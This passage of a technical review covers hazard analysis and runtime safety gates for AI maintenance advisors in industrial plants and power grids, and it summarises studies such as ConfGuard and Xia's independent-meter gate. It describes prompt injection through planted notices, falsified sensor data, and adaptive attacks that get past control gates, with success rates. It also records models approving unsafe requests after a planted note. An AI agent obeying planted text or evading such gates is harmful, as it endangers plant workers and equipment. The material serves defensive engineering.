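Torkildson and colleagues compared three methods for analysing both safety and security by applying them to Revolt, a three-metre model cargo ship that they operated remotely. The methods were STPA combined with STPA-Sec; FMVEA, a version of FMEA that adds security threats; and CHASSIS, in which analysts draw diagrams of how people could use and misuse the system.

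| Method | Hours | Hazards it was good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | 55, without mitigations | Failures of, or attacks on, a single component | Can overlook interactions between safety and security |
| STPA and STPA-Sec | 82, without mitigations | Unsafe interactions between components and people | Can overlook information leaks; slow with many variables |
| CHASSIS | 82.5, including some work on mitigations | Steps in the wrong order | Depends heavily on the experts who carry it out |

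Drawing the control structure alone took 30 hours for a small boat. For a refinery with thousands of machines, a company would have to choose a few critical systems to analyze. STPA also produces a list of scenarios but has no built-in way to rank them. Torkildson and colleagues suggest using FMVEA afterwards to compare the most important ones, and VTT, a Finnish research institute, includes a section on setting priorities in its 2023 guide to STPA.

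The team applied the methods one after another, beginning with FMVEA, so it knew the boat better by the time it used STPA and CHASSIS. This may partly explain why it found more hazards with them.

Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, avoided this problem by having two independent teams analyse the same design for an autonomous ship. One team used an extended version of STPA, and the other used a method based on uncontrolled flows of information and energy. But because each method had only one team, differences in the results could come from the people as easily as from the method. Like Torkildson and colleagues, they recommended a combination of methods.

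The choice of people may well matter as much as the choice of method. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* examined a related method and found that individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were much better. When experts reviewed the hazards that had been counted as false alarms, they found some of them credible. STPA has also shown only weak to moderate reliability when the same people repeated an analysis.

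Thomas (2025) reports in *Developing STPA Scenarios* that a stricter procedure for the last step makes the analysis more repeatable and often reveals previously unknown flaws. It also takes longer to teach. A plant could get some of the same benefit by having several people, including a technician who knows the pumps' actual condition, work separately before comparing notes.

All of these comparisons measured what analysts wrote down. None followed plants for years to see whether those that used STPA had fewer accidents or attacks, so the evidence supports using STPA to find problems but not any particular estimate of how much safer it makes a plant.

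### Hazard analysis for AI, and by AI

Torkildson and colleagues judged in 2018 that none of their three methods would suffice for a system that learns, because nobody can properly review its inner workings and its behaviour changes over time. They recommended continuous verification. An advisor whose vendor replaces the language model also needs it, because the documented control structure stays the same when the model changes.

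Later research has tried to adapt STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that the ordinary method finds only some of the hazards of systems that use machine learning, and proposes an extended version called DeepSTPA. Researchers on self-driving cars have similarly argued that analysts who draw the whole AI model as one controller can't see hazards that arise in its individual parts, and that the analysis should cover training and development as well as use.

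A maintenance advisor is easier to divide into components for analysis than a self-driving car's model, because it usually consists of separate programs. An analyst could draw the document store, the remaining-life model and the language model as separate boxes in the system diagram. A false service interval would then enter through the document store and a falsified vibration reading through the remaining-life model, so the two need different requirements. The diagram also needs to show the training records and the people who can change them. Nobody seems to have published an STPA study of an industrial maintenance advisor, so it isn't known how much this extra detail would improve the analysis.

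Researchers are also using language models to do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a system in which language models perform STPA and check their own work, following earlier attempts with ChatGPT. Such a system could help a small waterworks that can't spare anyone for 82 hours. The results on pooling suggest that several analyses are better than one, and software can produce many of them for little money.

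Ten analyses by the same language model may all miss the same hazard, whereas ten people are likely to have more varied experience. If the model analysing the advisor's hazards reads the plant's manuals and maintenance records, a false entry that misleads the advisor could also mislead the model. It seems sensible to let a language model propose hazards and have the plant's engineers decide which to dismiss.

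### Standards for safety and security

Standards bodies have also tried to bring the two fields together. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as TR 63069, explains how to apply IEC 62443 alongside IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. In the United States, the International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes technical report TR84.00.09. Its 2017 edition, *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, covers safety controls, alarms and interlocks as well as the SIS. The 2024 edition that replaced it calls for attention to security in every phase of a safety system's life, according to Bassett's *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2025).

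In Germany, plant operators and authorities assess IT security risks to safety equipment with a procedure from NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries. According to NAMUR's *NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised* (2024), the second edition also covers systems in which the operating and safety functions share a controller or a programming computer. A single fault or attack could affect both functions in such a system, so an analyst shouldn't simply multiply their failure rates.

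Process Online's *ISA updates ISA/IEC 62443 cybersecurity standard* (2025) reports a new edition of IEC 62443 part 2-1, which sets security requirements for a whole organisation, not just for individual machines.

TR 63069 and TR84.00.09 are guidance, but one of the underlying standards, IEC 61511 for the process industries, now requires a security risk assessment of the SIS, according to ISA's *Building a Resilient World*. A team could carry out that assessment carefully and never consider the AI advisor, which typically has no connection to the SIS. To catch the advisor's influence on tests and bypasses, the team would also have to assess the maintenance schedule and every program that can change it.

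## Tests of safeguards between the advisor and the plant

Researchers have proposed safeguards that don't rely on trusting the AI advisor. The advisor can propose any action, but a gate, a fixed program outside the AI model, decides which proposals reach the plant. Several groups tested such gates in 2026, mostly on simulated engines and power grids. The gates stopped most of the attacks they were designed to stop, but did worse against attackers who adapted. A gate that used the same false data as the advisor stopped almost no attacks.

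### An untrusted advisor

The design comes from operating systems, where an ordinary program can open a protected file only through the system, which first checks whether the program has permission. Similarly, the advisor has to send every work order or command through the gate. The gate only compares numbers with limits, so planted text that can mislead a language model has no effect on the gate's checks.

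A gate between the advisor and the plant works only if the advisor has no other route to the plant and the attacker can't change the gate. Arunkumar and colleagues, who designed a gate called ConfGuard, assume that the attacker can't reach its program, its settings or the data used to set its limits. The plant's operator has to make sure this is true, for example by running the gate on a computer that the advisor's vendor can't access.

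The gate also needs information about the state of the plant. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of a command to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute. The command is acceptable when the machine's light curtain, a protective light-beam sensor, is clear, and dangerous when something blocks the beam. Because the command's text is identical in both cases, a filter that reads only the text must be wrong in one of them.

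Taukoor and colleagues tested four small language models on 15 such pairs. When the models were not given the state of the machine, none judged more than one pair correctly, and the few successes came from random variation between answers. When they were given it, they got 0, 4, 11 and 13 pairs right. A simple program that applied the safety rules got all 15, though the researchers had used the same rules to define the right answers. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a language model can have the relevant facts and still misjudge the command, which is a good reason to make the gate a fixed program.

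Provenance gates check where information came from. For example, they can hold a work order for a person to review if its part number came from a contractor's note. Plausibility gates ignore the origin and check whether the proposed action makes physical sense for the machine. A falsified vibration reading from pump A arrives from the right sensor through the usual channel, so a provenance gate would not stop it, but a plausibility gate might. A provenance gate might catch a wrong part number that a plausibility gate would miss, because nothing about the pump's physical state contradicts the number.

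### Checking decisions against how engines wear

ConfGuard is a two-check plausibility gate for a maintenance agent that reads sensor data and manuals and writes work orders. Arunkumar and colleagues tested it mainly on FD001, a NASA dataset of simulated engines, with the small language model Qwen3-14B as the agent.

The history check runs before the language model does anything. An engine's remaining useful life (RUL) can't rise unless someone repairs the engine, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If the RUL model predicted 80 cycles ten cycles ago, it should predict about 70 now. ConfGuard escalates the case to a person if the new prediction is too far from the expected value.

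Predictions fluctuate even without an attack, so the gate needs a tolerance. The plant chooses what share of ordinary readings it is willing to escalate, and ConfGuard calculates the tolerance from the histories of unattacked engines. The guarantee requires at least 1/*ρ* − 1 histories, where *ρ* is the chosen share, so 5% requires 19 and 1% requires 99. An airline could supply them, but a plant with two cooling pumps would have to borrow data from other plants with similar pumps and similar use. The plant would also need a reliable record of repairs, because a new bearing does raise a pump's remaining life.

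The decision check comes after the language model has drafted a work order. The RUL model gives a range as well as a single number, and on ordinary data the range should contain the true value at least 90% of the time. ConfGuard applies a fixed rule to it:

- If the top of the range is below 25 cycles, the engine needs maintenance now.
- If the bottom is above 60 cycles, it needs no action.
- In all other cases, it needs an inspection.

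In the researchers' example, the prediction model estimates that an engine has 70 cycles left, with a range of 42.1 to 97.9. The rule calls for an inspection because the top of the range is not below 25 and the bottom is not above 60. A planted service notice leads the language model to order immediate maintenance instead. ConfGuard rejects the order because it doesn't match the rule. The language model gets one more attempt, and if that also fails, the case goes to a person.

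"No action" is one of the three possible answers, so the gate can also reject an unjustified decision to leave an engine alone. This is an advantage over human approval, which can't catch omissions.

However, because the range is so wide, the published rule would almost never trigger immediate maintenance, so the researchers probably used a different one. A plant that copied the published rule would delay urgent repairs. The researchers' remarks on cost suggest that they used a rule that triggers maintenance when the bottom of the range falls below 25. This rule gives the same result in the worked example, but it would send every engine with a predicted life below about 53 cycles for immediate maintenance, so a plant using it would often replace parts too early.

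### Results with and without the gate

The table compares ConfGuard with a prompt that includes the decision rule and warns the model about attacks, and with a provenance gate that the researchers built. The first three columns of results show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows the share of ordinary decisions that the gate passed to a person.

| Safeguard | Planted text changes the urgency | Planted text changes another field | Falsified readings | Ordinary decisions escalated |
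|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% | None |
| Provenance gate | 29% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| ConfGuard | 0% | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| ConfGuard and provenance gate | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the drop from 29% to 0% is partly due to how they define a successful attack. An attack of this type succeeds if it makes the urgency differ from what the rule requires, and ConfGuard rejects exactly those orders. Only a programming fault could have produced a higher figure, and 300 attacked cases revealed none. Security by design is valuable, but this result doesn't measure how well the gate would do against a more cleverly written attack text.

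The gate also eliminated the language model's ordinary mistakes, where "mistake" again means a departure from the rule. This result doesn't show that the rule leads to good maintenance.

The drop from 54% to 12% for falsified readings is better evidence, because the gate could fail this test and sometimes did. With the history check alone, the rate was 8%. Adding the decision check raised it to 12%, because the decision check enforces the rule even when the prediction behind it is false.

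ConfGuard also makes part of the language model's work redundant. In all 951 cases where the gate rejected an order, the second attempt matched the rule. The rule therefore determines the urgency of every order the gate releases. A plant could probably get the same protection more simply by having the fixed program set the urgency and the language model fill in the rest, including the part number, the technician's qualifications and the date, which ConfGuard doesn't protect.

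The main burden of using ConfGuard is the time planners spend on escalated cases. Its checks take about a tenth of a millisecond, compared with a median of 22.8 seconds for the language model. But if a plant makes 60 maintenance decisions a day, escalating 8% of them gives planners about five extra cases, or two and a half hours of work at the researchers' estimate of half an hour each. The escalation rate was lower, at 2.7%, when the researchers counted readings from the engines' whole recorded lives instead of only the period after wear had begun. A plant would see a rate closer to 8% for its ageing machines, which also need the most attention.

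### Where ConfGuard fails

ConfGuard was much less effective against an attacker who knew its settings and kept trying. Such an attacker could cause a false alarm for 63.8% of the readings from healthy engines, compared with 100% for a gate that had no history check and only tested whether predictions were within a fixed range. A partial repair that relies on regular human inspections reduced ConfGuard's rate to 48.0%.

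Against a persistent attacker, the suppression rate was 22.1% both with ConfGuard and with no gate. The paper's summary reports a fall from 15.1% to zero, but that applies to an attacker with a single attempt. The persistent attacker is more relevant to a plant, because a worn bearing stays in service for weeks, which leaves time for repeated attempts. On these engines, the RUL model limited suppression because it was much easier to push towards predicting an early failure than a long life. A model for another machine may not have the same bias.

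An attacker could also force ConfGuard to escalate 96.1% of decisions. At 60 decisions a day, that would mean almost 29 hours of checking per day. The attack causes no wrong work orders by itself, and a sudden rise in escalations would be hard to miss. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest watching for such a rise and limiting how many cases one machine can escalate, but they haven't tested either measure.

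The unprotected fields are the easiest gap to close. Planted text changed a part number, qualification or date in 16% of attempts with ConfGuard. Adding the provenance gate reduced this to zero, but this meant escalating 24% of the cases under that attack.

The researchers also tested the history check on recordings from a real air-production unit on the Porto metro. An attacker with one attempt could hide an approaching failure in 18.3% of critical readings, compared with 50.0% under a fixed range. The recordings contain only two failures, and the guarantee requires 19 histories, so this is only weak evidence of how the gate would perform on real equipment.

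### A gate that shares the advisor's false picture

ConfGuard's decision check shows what happens when a gate trusts a false prediction. Research on power grids has examined this problem more thoroughly.

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate that simulates each proposed action on a model of a small power grid before releasing it. A random generator stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 attacked trials. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 of them through, and the gate let through none. However, Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe, so the zero shows only that the program follows its own rule. When the real power lines could carry 20% less than the gate's records stated, the gate accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. Aging equipment could easily leave a plant with records that overstate capacity, even without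 an attacker.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when someone falsifies the data behind an AI agent's recommendations. The agent recommends whether to let solar power systems feed more electricity into a local grid. This raises the voltage nearby, which must stay within 5% of its normal value. Software estimates the voltages from various measurements, including data that the solar systems send through their vendors' cloud services. A gate then checks the agent's recommendation against the same estimate.

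Xia simulated a feeder, the part of a grid that supplies a local area, with 26 solar systems. Neither the agent nor the gate could see the true voltages. With honest data, the gate approved 3% of unsafe requests. When an attacker falsified the solar data, the gate approved 95%, even though it included the standard test for bad measurements. The agent and the gate agreed because both had the same false information, so their agreement was no evidence that the action was safe.

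Xia's alternative takes readings from four electricity meters that the attacker can't alter. It adds the predicted rise to each measured voltage and checks the sum against the limit:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Here 1 is the normal voltage. Suppose the true voltage is 1.045, the falsified estimate is 1.035, and the request would raise the voltage by 0.010. A gate that relies on the estimate calculates a result of 1.045 and approves the request, while the gate with its own meter calculates 1.055 and rejects it. If a request passes the check with its own meter, the gate also tries a quarter or half of the increase and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction.

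Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, compared with 3% for the gate without independent meters. However, Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit. Every safe request ended within 1% of it, and most of the rejected ones were among the closest. The gate should reject few requests that keep the voltage well below the limit.

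Making the original gate stricter would have worked much worse. With a safety margin of 1%, the gate rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones. Mixing the four meter readings into the general estimate also worked poorly. When Xia set this version and the direct check to reject about the same share of safe requests, the version with the mixed estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The estimate stayed mostly false despite the good readings. A plant that buys a separate vibration meter for pump A should therefore trust its reading over the others when they disagree, instead of averaging them.

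Adding meters improves safety but also blocks more safe requests. Unsafe approvals fell from 19% with one meter to 0.2% with sixteen, while rejections of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%. Rejections rise because each extra meter is another chance for an ordinary measurement error to exceed the limit. More accurate meters reduced both kinds of mistake in Xia's tests.

### What independence doesn't cover

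Xia then designed attacks specifically for the new gate and tried them on fresh cases. At first, 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia amended the gate, and attacks adapted to the amended version still got 20% through. This is much lower than 95%, and lower than the 78% for the version that mixed the meter readings into the estimate. But it is more than six times the headline figure of 3.1%, and a more inventive attacker might get more through. Any vendor that advertises a gate's success rate should say whether the attackers in the test knew how the gate worked.

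Ordinary mistakes in the records also led the gates to approve unsafe requests. Electricity reaches customers through three conductors, called phases, and grid records sometimes list a solar system under the wrong one. When this happened, the gate without independent meters approved 42% of unsafe requests, and Xia's gate approved 12%. Xia's gate had genuine meter readings, but it looked up each meter's phase in the same faulty records.

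A plant could make the same mistake with a separate instrument. If the labels of pumps A and B are swapped in the equipment register, a new vibration meter will give an accurate reading for the wrong pump. Someone has to walk to the pump and check the label at least once.

### Agents that check without a gate

Xia expected AI agents to make the same mistakes as the gate that shared their evidence, but they did much better. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) could choose to read the independent meters, and did so in 89% to 100% of the sessions without a gate. In 174 unsafe requests, falsified solar data alone never led them to cause a voltage violation. Independent information seems to have mattered more than whether the checker was a program or a language model.

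The agents were also cautious even in safe cases, where they allowed only 68% to 76% of the requested increase. A simple program that relied on the estimate but had to pass Xia's gate allowed 96%.

After the researcher planted a misleading note in the data, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests, Sonnet approved one, and Opus approved none. The independent gate would have stopped all three approvals. Across all the attacks and record errors, the gate removed seven violations in 330 decisions on unsafe requests.

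In a further test, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of sessions and Sonnet in all of them. Making its use compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were unsafe requests that the gate had wrongly approved. For a simple program that never used the gate voluntarily, the requirement prevented all 72 violations but also blocked everything else the program tried to do.

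A compulsory gate may therefore prevent few accidents in normal operation at a plant that uses one of the leading models. It is still worth having, because operators can't predict when the model will skip the check, and a vendor may replace the model with a weaker one. But all these results come from one simulated grid and one family of models.

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, studied a gate for unintentional errors by AI agents that forecast, estimate and control the state of a grid. Even without the gate, only three of the 257 errors they introduced into the forecasts and estimates led to an unsafe action, which suggests that many errors do no harm. With the gate, no voltage left the permitted range on the test days, but the grid had to hold back 8.9% more renewable power than it would have with an ideal controller. Simpler detectors with the same corrective steps did nearly as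 well, so a plant may not need the most elaborate gate.

### Scoring the action separately from the diagnosis

A plant also needs a way to test an advisor before putting it behind a gate. Most industrial tests measure whether the AI finds the right fault. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong thing to score, because an advisor can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. For example, it might correctly report that pump A's bearing is failing but recommend taking the pump out of service while pump B is disassembled.

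ADMITBench, released in August 2026, converts each recommendation into a structured record and checks it in five stages:

1. The record is complete and refers to real equipment.
2. The evidence is available, current and valid.
3. The advisor has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision to someone else.
4. The action is within the advisor's authority and follows the plant's procedures.
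5. A simulation or fixed rule predicts no unacceptable physical consequences.

A recommendation must pass all five stages to receive a score, which also takes its usefulness into account. Physical consequences count for 30% of the score. In an ordinary weighted average, an action that would burst the reactor could therefore still score 70% if it had perfect marks for everything else. Removing such an action from the ranking is much more sensible.

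The framework also accepts waiting, checking and escalating as proper answers. In one test case on a distillation column, the advisor must escalate because it has no authority to act. Accepting these answers is important for measuring resistance to manipulation, since a test that rewarded only decisive repairs would penalise an advisor that noticed a suspicious reading and asked for an inspection. The advisor's authority can shrink during an incident, but the advisor can't expand it by claiming that the situation is urgent.

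Misra and colleagues published the method and two example plants, a reactor and a distillation column, but no results for any model. ADMITBench evaluates recorded answers and doesn't run as a live gate. Its results depend on an accurate description of the plant. If that description gives the wrong interval for testing pump B, ADMITBench will pass a recommendation to postpone the test. It also doesn't measure whether an operator would notice the error.

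Two of its creators, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), have since used similar checks in a live simulation. In *OperAItor*, AI agents responded to 20 equipment faults in a hypothetical chemical plant, with no attackers involved. The paper compared no safeguard with several ways of checking each action, including fixed rules, a simulation of the plant and a second language model as a judge. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant had to stop in 13 scenarios without a check, seven with fixed rules and 15 with a language model as the judge. The judge did slightly worse than no check because a weak judge can block useful actions and approve bad ones.

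The US government has also begun building places to run such tests. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, where energy companies can upload an AI model and test how easily an attacker could make it behave unsafely or reveal confidential data. Its extension, Stormbreaker, followed in July and covers language models and AI agents in OT. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one part of a system at a time, such as its instructions, tools or surroundings, and measure the effect. They can also make a task harder until the model fails.

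This approach suits advisors well because the experiments with simulated nuclear operators showed that the same guardrail can help one model and do little for another. A vendor could use Stormbreaker to check whether a gate still works after changing models. The announcement includes no test results, so it isn't yet evidence about the safety of any product. Utilities, grid operators and vendors can ask to use the testbed. Chemical companies aren't listed as intended users, but the list isn't exclusive.

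### Hard-wired limits, one-way links and read-only access

Plants used simpler safeguards long before AI advisors. These safeguards limit what a computer can do to the process without checking whether its advice is right, so a false reading or persuasive text can't stop them from working. Each has a different drawback.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
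| Hard-wired limit | The process passing a fixed limit, regardless of the advice | Neglected tests, or a limit with the wrong setting | Equipment, tests and lost production when it acts |
| One-way data link | Commands from the advisor's network to the plant | A person carries out bad advice | Staff must enter changes themselves, and the advisor can't request new readings |
| Read-only access | Changes to work orders and set points by the advisor | A person copies bad advice, or someone changes the permissions | Staff time for typing and checking |
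| Gate | Proposals that break its rules | False data that the gate also uses, or fields it doesn't check | Escalations and rejected good proposals |

A hard-wired limit, such as the relay Marszal proposed, is the strongest of these safeguards for preventing an immediate disaster, but it has to stop production to do so. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, which had 11 independent safety functions, 18 of the 20 faults led to a shutdown when no AI agent intervened. The losses came to $399,000, or about $22,000 per shutdown, at the researchers' assumed prices. With three of the four language models, agents whose output had to pass a check reduced the number of shutdowns to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000.

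This gives plants a financial reason to let an AI system act, and a good reason to keep the safety functions outside its control. In four scenarios where the column lost cooling, no single action available to the agents could have prevented a shutdown. An agent able to bypass the safety functions might have kept the plant running until it had an accident.

Hard-wired limits are also difficult to adjust. If the plant changes its process, someone has to replace or reset the hardware, and a wrong setting may go unnoticed for years, like the one on T2's relief disk. Software limits are easier to change and can be more detailed. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts commercial air-drying equipment through a single program. The program accepts changes only to listed settings and within fixed ranges. It also limits the size of each step and the total change over time, imposes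 a waiting period, and checks whether a person has recently changed a setting. The limit on total change is especially useful because a series of small changes can be as harmful as one large one. However, the waiting period prevents the agent from making several quick corrections when something goes wrong.

Such limits hold no matter which language model proposes the action. *APEXA* (2026) describes five fixed checks on motor commands at a synchrotron, a research particle accelerator. In 200 tests with four different models and a simulated controller, no unsafe command got past the checks. Fixed limits are easy to define for a motor's position and speed, but harder to define for a maintenance schedule. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a system that applies the same interlocks to an AI agent as to the operators' panels. Nobody has tested that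 system against deliberate attempts to break it.

A one-way data link uses hardware to let measurements leave the plant's network while blocking all incoming data. This is more reliable than a software setting, which an intruder or a careless administrator can change. It also fits the guidance of CISA and ASD's ACSC, which prefer pushing data out of the plant. The link does little to limit an advisor that only plans repairs for the coming weeks, because a planner can enter the few resulting work orders by hand.

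However, a one-way link hinders the independent checks that worked best in Xia's experiments, because an advisor outside the plant can't request a fresh reading from a separate meter or test a small change first. The plant could send the extra readings out continuously, or put the gate on the plant's side of the link and have staff pass proposals to it. Both options need more equipment or work, but they keep the independent check without opening a path for commands.

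Read-only access is the easiest safeguard to introduce and to weaken. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for programming industrial controllers with four levels of access. The assistant can only give advice as text at the lowest level, and can load a program onto a controller after an engineer confirms at the highest. A plant may start at the lowest level and then grant more access in reasonable steps to save time. The plant should repeat its tests at each step, since a model that was safe when it could only write text may not be safe when it can change work orders.

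None of these three engineering safeguards makes anyone repair pump A's bearing or test pump B on time. A gate can help only if it also checks decisions to do nothing, as ConfGuard does, or compares the schedule with a test calendar that the advisor can't change.
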